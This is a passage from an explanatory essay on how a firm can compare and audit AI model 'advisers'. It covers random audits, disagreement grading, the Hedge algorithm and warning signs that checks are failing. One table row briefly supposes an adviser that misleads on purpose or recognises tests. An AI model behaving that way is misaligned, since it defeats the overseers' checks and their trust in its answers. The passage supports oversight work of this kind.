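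The best checker can also depend on the question. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, alternated easy and hard problems and let a program learn which of two checkers to use. On mathematics, it picked the cheaper checker for 55% of easy problems and 19% of hard ones. It solved 73% of the problems, compared with 68% and 70% with each checker alone, and at a lower cost. But the program also used the agreement among several answers to the same question, which may explain part of the gain.

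### Auditing the answers nobody checked

Every check adds to the adviser's record, but a record made only from doubtful answers is misleading. Suppose an error costs $20,000, so the firm checks only A's 200 doubtful answers. The check finds about 24 errors. Dividing by the 70% catch rate gives an estimate of 34 errors, or 17% of the doubtful answers, but A's true error rate over all its answers is 5%.

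The bias can also put advisers in the wrong order. Suppose B's 200 least confident answers contain 36 of its 40 errors. Its error rate on the checked answers is then 18%, worse than A's 17%, although B makes fewer errors overall. B looks worse because its confidence score is better at picking out its mistakes.

Random audits correct this. If the firm audits one in ten of the 800 confident answers, each error it finds counts as ten. On average, the 80 audits find 1.6 errors, which count as 16, and adding these to the 34 gives the correct total of 50. In general, an error found with probability q counts as 1/q errors. Kiyani and colleagues use the same correction to adjust their thresholds. They point out that a system which never verifies the answers it accepts could keep accepting wrong ones indefinitely without any sign of trouble.

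The auditor must be more reliable than the ordinary check, or the audit will miss the same errors. In the running case, the auditor is the specialist, who should again answer before seeing A's answer. The items to audit must also be selected at random, like the test questions.

An audit of 80 answers is far too imprecise to compare A with B. The standard error of the estimated total is about 12 errors, and in nearly one year in five the audit finds none. But it can still detect a large rise in the error rate. If the rate among the confident answers rose from 2% to 10%, the audit would find about eight errors instead of one or two.

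The specialist can compare two advisers by grading only the questions where their answers differ, since the others can't change which one leads. A and B would have differed on about 50 of the 1,000 questions in the firm's test if, as assumed earlier, their wrong answers match 60% of the time. The 3,100 shared questions needed to tell A from B would produce about 155 disagreements, which the specialist could grade in less than a year. The specialist can stop sooner if one adviser's lead is larger than the number of disagreements left to grade.

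Checking only the cases where two advisers differ shows which adviser is better, but not how good either one is. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Regrading the five reports on which the two methods differed showed that they were tied. Regrading all 48 showed that each was right on only eight. The firm therefore also needs random audits, which reveal the errors that both advisers make.

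### Updating the ranking with Hedge

Some firms could update the ranking after every question instead of once a year. The standard method is Hedge, which generalizes the older weighted majority method. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces it with a gambler who divides each bet among friends according to how well they have done so far. The gambler wants to finish the season almost as well off as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet.

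With five advisers, each starts with a weight of one fifth. For each question, the firm picks an adviser at random, with chances proportional to the weights. It then grades all five answers and multiplies the weight of every adviser that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. For 1,000 questions, the usual formula gives η = 0.11, so each error cuts an adviser's weight by about 11%.

The method has a guarantee that holds whatever order the errors come in. Let N be the number of advisers, T the number of questions and L the number of errors the best adviser makes. At the end, the total weight is at least the best adviser's own weight, e^(−ηL)/N. But every error the firm can expect to make also reduces the total weight. Comparing the two shows that the firm's expected errors exceed L by at most

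(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η is √(8·ln N/T), which limits the extra errors to √((T/2)·ln N), according to *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024). For five advisers (N = 5) and 1,000 questions (T = 1,000), the limit is about 28 extra errors.

That is a lot compared with the 40 errors B makes in a year, or the 50 A makes. Freund and Schapire give a tighter limit for cases where the best adviser makes few errors. If it makes at most 50, the limit is about 14 extra errors. But using A all year would lead to only ten more errors than using B, so neither guarantee helps the firm.

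Hedge often makes fewer errors than its guarantee allows, but here it learns too slowly to make much difference. Suppose the firm uses it to choose among B and four advisers that are each as good as A. After 1,000 questions, B would typically hold about 44% of the weight. The firm would make about seven more errors than if it had used B throughout, compared with eight if it had picked an adviser at random each time. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, prove that if one adviser is consistently better, a version of Hedge with a falling learning rate makes only a limited number of extra errors, however long it runs. When that adviser is better by one percentage point, however, their limit is more than 3,000 extra errors.

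Over 100,000 questions, however, the limit is about 284 extra errors, while using A instead of B would cause 1,000. Hedge therefore suits a company that answers thousands of customer questions and learns the outcomes quickly.

It also needs a grade for every adviser on every question. If the firm sees only the chosen adviser's result, and only when it audits, it has to scale up each error it finds. Suppose the firm has a 20% chance of choosing an adviser and a 10% chance of auditing the answer. It then records an average of one in 50 of that adviser's errors, so each must count as 50. At the learning rate above, one such error would remove over 99% of the adviser's weight, and the firm would have to learn much more slowly to avoid this. Hajihashemi and Shen use this correction to choose between checkers. Their limit on extra losses grows as audits become rarer.

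Allowing for ruinous errors would also make the ranking barely respond to ordinary ones, because Hedge assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1. If a $5.1m loss counts as 1, a $100,000 error counts as about 0.02 and cuts an adviser's weight by only 0.2%.

### Late outcomes and new versions

Many outcomes become known too late for any of these updates, or never become known. Advisers that have been in use longer then look worse, because more of their errors have been found. Suppose A and a newer model have each answered 1,000 questions and made 50 errors. If 30 of A's errors have been found after three years and five of the newer model's after six months, their apparent error rates are 3% and 0.5%.

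The firm should compare answers of the same age and treat an answer as ungraded until someone has examined it, because an answer that drew no complaint may still be wrong. An audit can supply a provisional grade within days, and the firm can correct that grade if the actual outcome differs. When nobody can grade a forecast early, the firm has to rely on older records and limit the loss from any one decision.

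The vendor may replace the model before late outcomes arrive. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, extend Hedge to advisers that join later. They compare each newcomer's results with the firm's only from the date it joined, so it starts with no inherited record and no penalty for lacking one. Their guarantee is only slightly weaker for advisers that join late. It covers losses such as the squared error of a probability forecast, and they expect similar results for other losses.

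A new version should also get some credit for its predecessor's record, since the two usually have much in common. Freund and Schapire allow unequal starting weights for this purpose. But the checks should start over. The firm could check every answer from the new version until it has graded a few hundred, then set new thresholds. If the vendor still offers the old version, the firm could run both for a while and have the specialist grade the answers where they differ.

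### Which balance suits which conditions

| Condition | Put more effort into choosing the adviser | Put more effort into checking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Many similar questions, enough to measure small differences | Too few questions to build a reliable record |
| Gap between advisers | One adviser removes most of another's errors | The best advisers are within a point or two of each other |
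| Ease of checking | A check costs nearly as much as doing the work, or misses most errors | A calculation, a proof or a source can settle the question |
| Reversibility | The firm can undo mistakes cheaply | One mistake could be ruinous, so the firm should also cap the possible loss |
| Trust in motives | Errors appear to be honest and the adviser has passed tests it couldn't recognise | The adviser may mislead on purpose, so checks need independent evidence |

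Some advice is important to check but hard to check, such as a forecast behind an irreversible investment. In that case, the firm may do best to make a smaller investment or leave the decision to people.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

- Audits find more errors than expected. If 2% of the confident answers are wrong, 80 audits will find five or more errors only about once in 50 years.
- Doubtful answers are wrong hardly more often than confident ones, so the threshold no longer separates them.
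- Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors than they used to, or approve answers faster although the questions are no easier.
- The specialist can't keep up, and staff ask the adviser again until an answer passes.
- The best adviser changes every few months, although the differences are within the margin of error. The firm is then paying to switch because of luck.
- The vendor has changed the model, but the thresholds and catch rates date from the previous version.
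- Nobody has found an error for a year. With an adviser like A, this almost certainly means that the checks and audits have stopped working.
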